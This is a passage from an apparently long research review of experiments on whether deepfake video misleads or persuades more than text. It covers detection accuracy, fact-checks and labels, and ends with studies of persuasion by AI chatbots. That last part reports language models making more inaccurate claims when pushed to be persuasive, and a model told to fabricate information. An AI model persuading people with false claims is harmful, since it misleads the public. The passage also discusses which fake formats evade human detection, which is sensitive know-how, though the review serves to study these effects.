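*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, conducted in autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. The researchers hired a professional impersonator of Elizabeth Warren, a senator who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination that year, and filmed her in a kitchen like the one in Warren's campaign videos. In each of several sketches, the impersonator said something that could have embarrassed Warren. The researchers modelled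 the scripts on past scandals in which microphones had caught Democratic politicians off guard, and kept the remarks plausible. Industry partners then helped turn the performances into deepfakes.

Participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the primary. Depending on their group, the feed also contained a deepfake, its audio alone, a text headline about the same scandal, the sketch presented openly as an impersonation, a real attack ad against Warren, or none of these.

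The table shows how many people thought the scandal was more likely real than not. The final figures come from Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, and the others come from an earlier draft that Nieman Lab quoted.

| Version | Believed it (final) | Believed it (draft) | Average belief from 1 to 5 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
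| Video | 42% | 47% | 3.22 |
| Audio | 44% | 48% | 3.34 |
| Text headline | 42% | 43% | 3.30 |

None of the differences between formats is statistically significant. In the draft, more viewers than readers leaned towards believing the scandal, but readers believed it more on average. If the six groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the final difference between video and text is about 4 percentage points. Video could therefore have a small advantage, but not one as large as the 25-point gap in the Indian WhatsApp experiment.

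In the draft, 30% of people believed an actor's impersonation even though it was openly presented as one. The share deceived by the deepfake was 17 percentage points higher, and a headline deceived almost as many people as the deepfake.

The effect on feelings is less clear. Participants rated Warren on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. According to the draft, people who saw the deepfake rated her 4.5 points lower than people who saw no scandal, and 2.9 points lower than people who read the headline. In the draft, the second difference is described as a null effect because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). But its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points lower to 0.2 points higher, so a small advantage for video is possible but not established.

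With an SD of 30 to 35 points, the estimate of 2.9 points equals 0.08 to 0.10 SD. That is almost the same as video's advantage on attitudes in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments (0.08 and 0.11 SD). Wittenberg and colleagues described their result as a minimal advantage, while the other team described its result as no advantage.

Wittenberg and colleagues found that video raised believability by more than a quarter of an SD, while the Warren videos were no more believable than the headline. One possible reason is that Wittenberg's clips were authentic and had no flaws to notice, whereas some viewers of the Warren deepfakes may have spotted odd facial expressions or an actor's comic timing, which could have cancelled the benefit of seeing and hearing her. The headline may also have benefited from appearing in a feed, because people can read a headline at a glance but may scroll past a video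 without playing it. Neither explanation has direct support from the experiment.

The deepfake did not lower feelings towards Warren significantly more than the attack advertisement did. A campaign that wanted to damage her could apparently have achieved a similar effect with a conventional advertisement, which carries less risk of scandal.

### An experiment in which only video did harm

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos implicating an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice caused "substantial reputational damage", while text-only fakes did not. The damage appeared in attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, and both cheapfakes and deepfakes did harm.

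This last result fits an argument Dan had made in a 2024 lecture, *Wahlkampf in Zeiten von KI* ("Election campaigns in the age of AI"). In line with the realism heuristic, Dan argued that deepfakes are persuasive because they are audiovisual. A fake video also gives the public apparent evidence that anyone can watch. If that is why such videos work, a clip that someone has slowed down or dubbed should be as persuasive as one made with machine learning, provided viewers don't notice the edit.

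Dan's finding conflicts with the Warren experiment less than it appears to. Dan found that video did harm and text did not, which can be true even when the gap between them is modest. In the Warren experiment, the deepfake lowered ratings by 4.5 points, 2.9 points more than the headline, which implies that the headline lowered them by about 1.6 points. The deepfake's effect was clearly statistically significant, but the headline's probably would not have been. By Dan's standard, the Warren deepfake also damaged a politician and the text did not. Barari and colleagues focused instead on the difference between the two formats, which was too uncertain to count as a finding.

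An experiment can also find no harm from text because the harm is too small for it to detect. If Dan's participants had been split equally into four groups (deepfake, cheapfake, text and no scandal), each would have had about 520 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 SD and often misses smaller ones. The transcripts in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments moved attitudes by only 0.07 to 0.14 SD.

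Still, the word "substantial" suggests that Dan's videos did more damage than the Warren deepfake, whose effect on feelings was about 0.13 to 0.15 SD. Dan also used several different messages for each kind of fake (a multiple-message design), so a single unusually convincing clip is unlikely to explain the result. Dan's study is the best evidence so far that fake video can harm a politician when fake text has little effect.

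### A missile strike and a peace deal

Hameleers and van der Meer found both patterns in a single experiment. In December 2023, they showed 982 American adults mock news articles containing two false claims. One was that a missile had hit flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, and the other was that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had agreed a peace deal. Participants saw the claims as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with footage taken out of context. They used 7-point scales to rate the articles' credibility, their own emotions and their willingness to engage with the articles.

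For MH370, the format made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. For Ukraine, people rated the footage as more credible than text and were more willing to engage with it. The footage also did better than the AI-generated image, but by a smaller margin. Emotions did not differ between formats for either story, which counts against the idea that visual falsehoods work mainly by provoking emotion.

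Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that out-of-context video can serve as plausible evidence on polarising issues. Real footage of Putin and Zelenskyy is also easy to find, and viewers know what the two men look like. But a gap that is significant for one story and not for the other does not prove that the gaps differ. If the nine groups in the experiment were equal in size, about 220 people saw each format, counting those who later read a fact-check. With groups of that size, the experiment would have missed a true advantage of 0.26 SD nearly a quarter of the time, so it could have missed a moderate effect for the MH370 story.

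The AI images were also still while the authentic footage moved, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people trusted the footage because it was real or because it was video. The first explanation would fit the effect of the genuine class photograph in the Slime experiment. Adding AI-generated video or authentic stills to the comparison could separate these explanations.

Other experiments from the University of Amsterdam, where Hameleers works, mostly found no advantage for video. *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* (2022) tested 1,244 people in the Netherlands with a deepfake of a Dutch politician and a text version of the same disinformation. The deepfake was less credible than authentic news on the same topic and no more persuasive than the text. In both formats, the disinformation mainly affected the judgments of people who already tended to agree with its arguments.

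*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024) reports two experiments, one with political cheapfakes and one with deepfakes. Neither kind of video was more credible than the same disinformation in text. The deepfakes were less credible than cheapfakes with a similar anti-immigration message, but that comparison is weaker because the two were tested in separate experiments.

*How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) similarly found, in two experiments with 874 and 733 people, that edited video was no more credible than text or images alone. Disinformation could lower support for the politician it targeted, but richer formats did not make it more damaging. However, cheapfakes could mislead people and harm the politician when other users endorsed them. Credible sources likewise mattered more than pictures in Nadarevic and colleagues' experiments on truthiness.

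Still images have had slightly more effect in this research. In a 2020 experiment, Hameleers, Powell and colleagues found that false text was slightly more credible with images than without them. Dan's lecture cites the result as evidence that pictures lend credibility to misinformation. The effect is similar in size to the truthiness effect, and both concern images added to text rather than images that replace it.

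A master's thesis by Lussier-Daigneault (2025) compared climate disinformation as video, audio and text among 533 people, half of whom first read a generic warning. It suggests that general distrust of online content may outweigh the mental shortcuts people use for different formats. If so, format may matter less as audiences become more suspicious, but one student project that tested a single piece of disinformation is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

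### What a fact-check can undo

In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the harm from the fake videos and in some cases eliminated it. Hameleers and van der Meer also found that fact-checks lowered the credibility of both false stories, by roughly the same amount for text, images and video. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the 2020 experiment also recommends fact-checks as an effective way to debunk false information. These results don't support the fear that people will keep believing what they have seen even after a written correction.

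PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which fact-checks did not repair the damage that deepfakes did to the reputations of an American and a Dutch politician. The American deepfake showed the politician expressing sympathy for the rioters who entered the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigration. A fact-check can persuade people that a video is fake without restoring their opinion of the person in it, so studies that measure only the video's credibility may overstate how well corrections work.

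Fact-checks also have an advantage in experiments, because researchers show the correction to the same people who saw the fake, usually within minutes. Dan points out in a lecture that someone could release an incriminating fake just before an election, when there is too little time to debunk it. Even a correction that works perfectly helps only those who see it. If 10,000 residents of Harwick watch the fake bribe and 2,000 of them read the correction before voting, the other 8,000 vote with whatever impression the clip left.

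### Explanations with some direct evidence

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Barari and colleagues found no difference between video and text in belief, but a possible small difference in feelings. Participants aged 65 or older reacted more strongly to the fake scandals than younger people did, although they were equally good at recognising them as fake. *Beyond Credibility* did not test text, but it found that fake videos harmed a politician's reputation even though viewers gave them little credibility. A study that measures only credibility could therefore miss some of the harm.

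This can only partly reconcile Dan's results, which concern attitudes, emotions and votes, with studies that focused on credibility. *You Won't Believe What They Just Said!* measured persuasion as well as credibility, and the 2025 cheapfake experiments measured support for the politician, but neither found that video had a larger effect than text.

The Irish experiment with homemade deepfakes suggests that quality matters too, since the paid service had an advantage over free tools. But newer technology does not necessarily deceive more people. Dan found harm from both cheapfakes and deepfakes, and *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* found cheapfakes more credible. These results are compatible if the effect depends on how natural a clip looks. A cheapfake can keep the politician's real face and most of the original footage, while an early deepfake may get the mouth or voice slightly wrong.

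Captions and typefaces can also reveal that a clip is fake. Nieman Lab noticed that some of the fake news clips in a second experiment by Barari and colleagues had captions with the wrong spacing or a typeface unlike the real channel's. Regular viewers might have become suspicious even if the politician looked perfect. Better production may explain why Dan's results differed from those of the Warren experiment, but this is still a guess because the two studies also differed in their scandals, audiences and presentation of the fakes.

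The number and choice of falsehoods also affect the results. Hameleers and van der Meer showed the same people two stories and found a significant advantage for video with only one. Their study would seem to support Dan if they had used only the Ukraine story, or Barari and colleagues if they had used only the MH370 story.

Suppose, as an invented example, that video's advantage over text averages 0.10 SD but varies between stories with an SD of 0.15. A researcher who tests one story chosen at random would find that text does better about a quarter of the time, even with unlimited participants. The advantage for a single story could easily fall anywhere between −0.19 and 0.39 SD, while an average over nine stories would usually fall between 0 and 0.20 SD. Recruiting more people for the same story makes the estimate for that story more precise but does not reduce the variation between stories.

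Nobody has measured how much the advantage of fake political video varies between stories. Wittenberg and colleagues found similar results across their authentic clips, so the variation could be smaller than in this example. The Warren experiment used several scripts, but all featured the same politician and impersonator in similar settings, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of scandal.

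### Explanations that are still guesses

The severity of the scandal could affect the results in either direction. In the second experiment by Barari and colleagues, participants sorted authentic news clips from deepfakes. Only 21% correctly identified a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation before the election. More sensational deepfakes were easier to spot, so people may be less likely to believe a more damaging scandal.

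But this comparison involved only videos. A headline announcing Trump's resignation would also have met with disbelief, perhaps even more than the video did. The disagreement is about the gap between video and text, which could widen for a serious accusation because people want proof before they accept it. The Warren scripts consisted of plausible remarks, which a headline can convey almost as well as a recording can. Sex and corruption scandals are more likely to involve something a camera can show. In Harwick, video may add a lot to the accusation about the envelope changing hands but little to a written quotation of the mayor insulting a colleague. Testing this would require mild and serious versions of the same scandal, each presented both as video and as text.

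A second possible explanation is prior knowledge of the politician. Many Americans already had firm opinions of Warren by autumn 2020, which limited how far any fake could move them. Viewers lack such firm opinions of a less familiar politician, and have fewer memories of the person's real voice, manner and positions to check a clip against. If Dan's participants knew less about their politician, that could help explain the larger damage.

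The evidence gives this idea only limited support. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the Warren scandals, and people with more sexist attitudes were also more likely to believe them. However, the differences between video, audio and text within each of these groups were tiny. People who knew more about politics were no better at recognising the fakes in any format, and people inclined towards conspiracy theories found the MH370 story more credible in every format. Existing beliefs clearly influence who accepts a falsehood, but these results don't show that they influence how much more believable video makes it. General political knowledge is also a poor measure of familiarity with one person. A proper test would show the same fake with a famous politician and an obscure one.

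The last candidate is the quality of the text. The text was a headline in the Warren experiment, a mock news article in Hameleers and van der Meer's, and an annotated transcript in Wittenberg and colleagues'. A vague sentence might do less damage than a detailed article with names, dates and quotations, so video would look more powerful when compared with the vague sentence. Text length had this kind of effect in *Let's Get Reel*, though that experiment did not test false accusations against politicians.

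The Warren results complicate this explanation, because a bare headline was as believable as a professionally made deepfake. A short text may be easier to believe because it contains few details that could seem wrong, and readers can imagine whatever version of the remark they find plausible. Its brevity could also limit the damage to attitudes, since a reader who believes that Warren said something embarrassing hasn't heard her say it. If so, a longer text might be less believable but do more to worsen readers' attitudes toward her. None of these experiments gave some readers a headline about a fake scandal and others a full article, which would test this possibility.

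## Detecting fakes, and being influenced by known ones

The experiments on fabricated scandals measured how far people believed a story or how it changed their view of a politician. Other researchers test whether people can tell real clips from fake ones, but people with the same score on such a test can believe different numbers of fakes. Suppose two people each watch ten clips of a mayor, five of them fake. One accepts every clip as real and the other dismisses every clip as fake. Both get five right, the 50% that guessing would produce on average. But the first person now believes five fake clips, while the second believes none and has also rejected five genuine ones.

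A score near 50% therefore doesn't show that fakes deceive people. The measures of accuracy (d′) and response bias from the truthiness experiments can also help interpret such scores. In most detection tests, researchers also tell participants to look for fakes, whereas people reading a news feed get no such instruction.

### More channels, more clues

Sound and pictures make a message seem more real, but they also give a forger more chances to make mistakes. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 2,215 participants, that tested which effect matters more. The researchers gave participants real and fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and randomly varied the format of each speech for each person. In the fakes, software matched the president's lips to words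 spoken by a voice actor or, in later experiments, by a text-to-speech program trained on his voice. The table shows the share of correct answers in two of the experiments.

| Format | Voice-actor fakes (501 people) | Text-to-speech fakes (1,006 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

In the larger experiment, accuracy was higher with video and sound than with a transcript, by about 27 percentage points for fabricated speeches and about 12 points for real ones. People therefore accepted the fakes less often as video than as text, the opposite of what the realism heuristic predicts. Video raised belief in the real speeches, which agrees with the earlier comparison of 72 authentic clips and their transcripts.

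This advantage depends on flaws in the fakes. A group of 302 people recognised 83% of deepfakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a synthetic one. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues paired authentic footage with either the president's own voice or an actor's, which approximates a generator that produces perfect pictures. People recognised the actor about 85% of the time from audio alone, but adding the genuine footage lowered this to about 75%.

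In the last experiment, the researchers did not mention authenticity. They asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech and counted the responses that expressed suspicion. These made up 32% of responses to deepfake videos, 13% to fake audio clips and 7% to fake transcripts, compared with 5% to 9% for real speeches. Video again gave people the most clues, but about two-thirds of the responses to deepfake videos expressed no suspicion. Tests in which people are asked whether something is real or fake therefore probably overstate how often they notice fakes in everyday life.

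### Pooled scores near chance

Results across the field are worse. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, reports these average accuracies for each modality.

| Modality | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38% to 83% |
| Video | 57% | 48% to 67% |
| Image | 53% | 42% to 65% |
| Text | 52% | 37% to 66% |
| All | 56% | 49% to 62% |

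Every interval includes 50%, so the analysis found no clear sign that people do better than guessing. The intervals are also too wide to rank the modalities, and the one for audio is consistent with anything from very poor to very good performance. The estimates come from different studies with different fakes, whereas Groh and colleagues presented the same speeches in several formats. Their participants also had the advantage of knowing how both presidents look and sound.

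The meta-analysis also reports an odds ratio of 0.64, which implies only a 39% chance of catching a deepfake. Both figures could be right if people tend to call things real, because they would then miss more fakes but correctly identify more authentic items. Training with feedback, help from AI tools and exaggerating the fakes' flaws raised accuracy to 65%.

Telling people that a fake is present may not help much. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British experiment in which participants tried to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected by chance. People who had watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something odd as those who had watched a mix of real and fake ones.

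### Clips from newer generators

Most papers in the meta-analysis tested fakes that current generators have surpassed. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used clips from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips of one person speaking. They also judged clips from two collections of deepfakes made with earlier methods, such as face swapping. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the two percentages beside them.

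| Collection | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 (newer generators) | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.13 |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 |

Participants in Shykula and colleagues' study could still tell the new fakes from real footage to some extent. They called 52.6% of the new fakes fake, compared with 24% of the real clips. If the fakes had looked just like real footage, the two rates would have been about the same. Shykula and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call 52.6% "barely above chance" and subtitle their paper "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". Participants' ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, was about 32% lower than for DeepSpeak v2 and 43% lower than for CelebDF++.

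Participants recognised as fake only 25% of the clips made with LTX 2.3, a generator that anyone can download. It made each clip by animating the first frame of a real video, which took about three minutes on a single high-end processor. The 25% figure is almost exactly what would be expected if the clips were indistinguishable from real video, though with 107 answers the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Participants recognised 77% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75% of those from Wan 2.6, so a generator's release date is a poor guide to how well it deceives people.

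Two other recent tests found accuracy of around 60%. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 Americans silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants got 62.5% right, with a d′ of 0.66 and almost no bias towards answering real or fake. On average they had expected to get 62% right, but they overrated themselves by about 13 percentile points compared with other people. Those who were more certain than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the clips, though this correlation may only mean that some people give high ratings to every question.

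In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people recognised 79% of the fake clips that animated a still image but only 43% of those generated from a written description. They also called 36% of the real clips fake, so they could barely distinguish the text-generated clips from real footage. Shykula and colleagues tested three generators with both methods and found that, for two of them, the clips that started from an image were harder to spot. The generators and subjects differed, so neither method is reliably more deceptive.

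The clips in *DF26* and *Sure Enough to Share?* had no sound, so it is hard to say how much newer generators have changed the comparison with text. Averaged over real and fake clips, accuracy in *DF26* was 64%, the same as Groh and colleagues found for silent video without subtitles. Groh and colleagues' participants did far better when they could hear the speaker. Sound might also help people spot fake clips from 2026, or synthetic voices might now be too convincing for it to help. A test would have to present new clips with sound and include a transcript.

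Detection also becomes less useful when fakes are rare. Suppose a Harwick resident performs as well as the volunteers in *DF26* and sees 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. She would flag about 53 of the fakes and about 2,400 authentic clips. If she disbelieved every clip she flagged, most of the clips she rejected would be authentic. If she learned to ignore her suspicions, she would believe more of the fakes.

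### Doubted and still damaging

A fake can still influence people who recognise it as fake. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed 802 people in Austria one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. One version used an original clip from an interview about Christian values in Europe. The other three had a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. Of these three, one kept the original clip, one used a cheapfake with audio spliced in from another interview, and one used a deepfake in which a voice imitator said that Christian refugees were particularly welcome.

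Participants rated the post's credibility, their agreement that von der Leyen wanted to give preference to Christian refugees, and her integrity, all from 1 to 7.

| Version | Credibility | Agreement with the false claim | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Original clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
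| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The paper prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals imply 2.73, so two digits have probably changed places.)

The deepfake was the least credible version, yet people who saw it agreed with the false claim more than people who saw the original did, by 0.30 SD. The difference for the cheapfake was 0.44 SD. A further analysis found no sign that the effect on the false belief worked through credibility. People may remember what they saw and heard but forget whether they trusted it. They may also have judged the recording and the accusation separately. Von der Leyen is a Christian Democrat, and there had been news reports of discrimination at the EU's borders, so a person could reasonably think the clip was fake but still find the claim plausible.

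The shift was also modest. Average agreement rose from just below the middle of the scale to about the middle, so viewers became less sure the claim was false but were not convinced it was true. Only one of the four false statements in the questionnaire showed an effect, and that statement closely resembled the caption.

The group that saw the original clip with a false caption is the most useful for the comparison with text, because the falsehood reached them only in writing. Their agreement was 0.40 points higher than that of the group given the accurate caption, and the deepfake added another 0.14 points, or about 0.07 SD. Neither difference is statistically significant, with about 200 people in each group. The experiment shows that a fake can mislead people who doubt it, but not that the fake footage misled them more than the false caption did.

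The damage can also fade. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), fact-checks reduced belief in deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma without restoring the politicians' reputations. Petrova (2026) describes the study in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues surveyed over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine videos of the politicians, but still thought less of both politicians after watching them. The damage had largely gone by the end of the week.

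The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, perhaps because opponents' ratings had little room to fall. Watching the deepfake twice did not make it more believable, but it did lower ratings further in the United States. Viewers' opinions on the issues did not change, so Americans who heard the fake Pelosi defend the Capitol rioters did not come to view the rioters more favorably. The recovery in ratings suggests that the clips caused a temporary dislike more than a lasting belief about what the politicians stood for, though a real campaign could repeat the message before the dislike faded.

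The fact-check in Dan's experiment undid more of the damage, perhaps because the politician was fictitious and participants had little information beyond the video and its correction.

### After a warning

A fact-check comes after the video has already made an impression. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a warning beforehand works better. In the first of three experiments, participants watched an invented official, John Carter, admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A notice beforehand said that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". A control group received no warning and watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words.

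Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. Of the 75 people in the warned group, 52 said they thought the video was a deepfake. Those 52 also averaged 0.87, and 28 of them (54%) cited its content as a reason to think Carter guilty.

The second experiment measured the warning's effect by adding groups that saw the deepfake without one. Guilt averaged 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with one and −0.29 in the control group. The warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, though this estimate is rough because each of these groups had only 34 to 48 people. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered guilt almost as much, to 0.73, without making people any more likely to think that this video was fake. It also lowered guilt when the video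 was real, from 2.18 to 1.49, which is a drawback if the aim is to preserve trust in authentic footage.

The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Ratings of her guilt were 2.00 for an unlabelled real video and 1.04 for the labelled deepfake. Half of the 30 people who knew the video was fake still relied on its content to conclude that she had eaten meat.

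The main weakness is that the whole case was fictional. In a made-up story, a fake confession may look like a hint from the author about what happened. Participants had no other evidence about Carter, and a wrong answer could not hurt a real person. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that how the task was framed could explain part of the confession's influence.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Participants read statements about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" reduced how guilty participants thought the politician was, but perceived guilt stayed well above the level in the group that saw no video.

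In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even when viewers heard the unflattering introduction and were also warned, about half of the video's effect remained. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in a story. Nobody else in the case was a suspect, so rejecting the accusation left the accident unexplained. If this is right, naming another driver should weaken the deepfake more than a stronger warning would.

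This explanation applies equally to written accusations. Psychologists had already found that people go on using false information after a clear correction (the continued influence effect), and much of that research used text. Neither team tested a written version of the accusation with the same warning, so their results show that labelled deepfakes keep some influence, but not whether they keep more than labelled text.

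### Labels on pictures and labels on text

Laws and platforms mostly rely on milder labels, which describe how something was made and let readers draw their own conclusions. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested such labels on misleading AI-generated images that had circulated on social media. Across two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw one post, with or without a label, and later rated how much they believed its claims.

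Labels reduced belief by an average of 0.21 SD in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second. In the first, "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 SD and "manipulated" by 0.27 SD. In the second, a label saying that AI had made the image and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 SD. "AI-generated" alone had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post.

Labeling text as AI-generated did not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and the AI label did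 not reduce this effect, even though 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

Another study suggests that labels can work on text as well as pictures, so the medium may not explain why they sometimes fail. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. People rated headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them.

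The effect of an AI label probably depends less on the modality than on whether the outcome is belief in an event or opinion on a policy. Readers who believe a headline are trusting that somebody checked the facts, and a photograph of an arrest is evidence only if a camera was there. In both cases, learning that AI was involved gives people a reason to doubt the event. The reasons in an argument for paying student athletes, however, are as good or bad whoever wrote them. If so, a label should weaken the effect of a generated clip of the Harwick mayor taking an envelope, but have little effect on a clip of a generated presenter arguing for the housing scheme.

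None of these three teams tested the same label on both an image and a written version of the same claim. Wittenberg and colleagues note that earlier research on AI labels had mostly used text, and they warn that labels may work differently on pictures. Comparing results across the studies can't show whether they do, because the claims, label wording and questions all differed. The results for sharing hint that the "AI-generated" label has less effect on images than on headlines. To find out, researchers would need to show the same falsehood as an image and as text, each with and without the label, and compare how much the label lowers belief in each format.

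## Chatbots, voices and video avatars

In the experiments covered so far, researchers fixed the text before anyone read it. A headline about the Harwick mayor is the same for every resident, but a chatbot can respond to each resident's doubts. If a resident types that the mayor has always seemed honest, the chatbot can reply with a date, a sum of money or a supposed witness, whether or not any of it is true. A finished video clip can't do this, however realistic it looks. Whether video persuades more than text may therefore depend on whether the text is interactive.

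Most chatbot experiments measure attitudes towards policies or candidates, so they are better evidence of whether a chatbot could win support for the developer's housing scheme than of whether it could convince people that the bribe happened. Chatbots can also change beliefs about events. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites experiments in which chatbots led people to adopt or abandon conspiracy theories.

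### A conversation against a fixed message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. Others read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

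Conversation moved opinions more than the fixed message did, by 2.94 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the fixed messages moved opinions by about 7 points. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, 36% to 42% of their effect remained.

A gain of about 3 points is close to video's advantage over transcripts in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues (2.4 to 3.3 points, if the standard deviation is 30). Making a text interactive may therefore increase its persuasiveness about as much as turning it into video, although the two sets of experiments used different people, issues and texts.

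The conversations also gave people far more to read and lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. A long article making the same points might have worked as well as the chatbot, but none of the experiments tested one. The 41% and 52% figures therefore combine the effects of interaction, extra content and extra time.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, but found no evidence that interacting with the AI or tailoring the message worked better than one generic text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that smaller studies had produced results different from theirs. A small study can easily miss a gap of 3 points. The conversations also differed, as one of the interactive versions in *Testing theories* used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws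 out a person's own reasons for change. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to begin by exploring the participant's views, the models persuaded less than when told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

### How much information a chatbot delivers

Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the experimental conditions. But the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, so other factors, such as how expert the chatbot sounded, could explain part of this relationship.

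Telling one version of GPT-4o to use information raised the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from fewer than 10 to over 25, but lowered the share that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The errors don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

These results are the best support so far for the theory that text persuades because it carries more argument. The debater study tested the idea by comparing AI models with 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could earn cash bonuses. In typed conversations with members of the public, they moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

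In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The researchers also tested a restricted AI that wrote messages about as long as the debaters' and sent them about as slowly. The table shows how far each persuader fell behind the unrestricted AI in the same experiment. (The debaters' gap is larger here than the 4.6 points above, which comes from an analysis that pooled three experiments.)

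| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The difference in persuasion between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restrictions cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. They also slowed its replies, which gave people more time to think of objections, so the experiment can't separate the persuasion lost to fewer claims from that lost to slower replies.

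The two versions of the AI used the same modality, but their effects differed by about 4 points, more than video's estimated advantage over a transcript. This is further evidence that the result of comparing video with text depends on which text is used.

People in these conversations were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of inaccurate claims (0.05). Most of the persuasion also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

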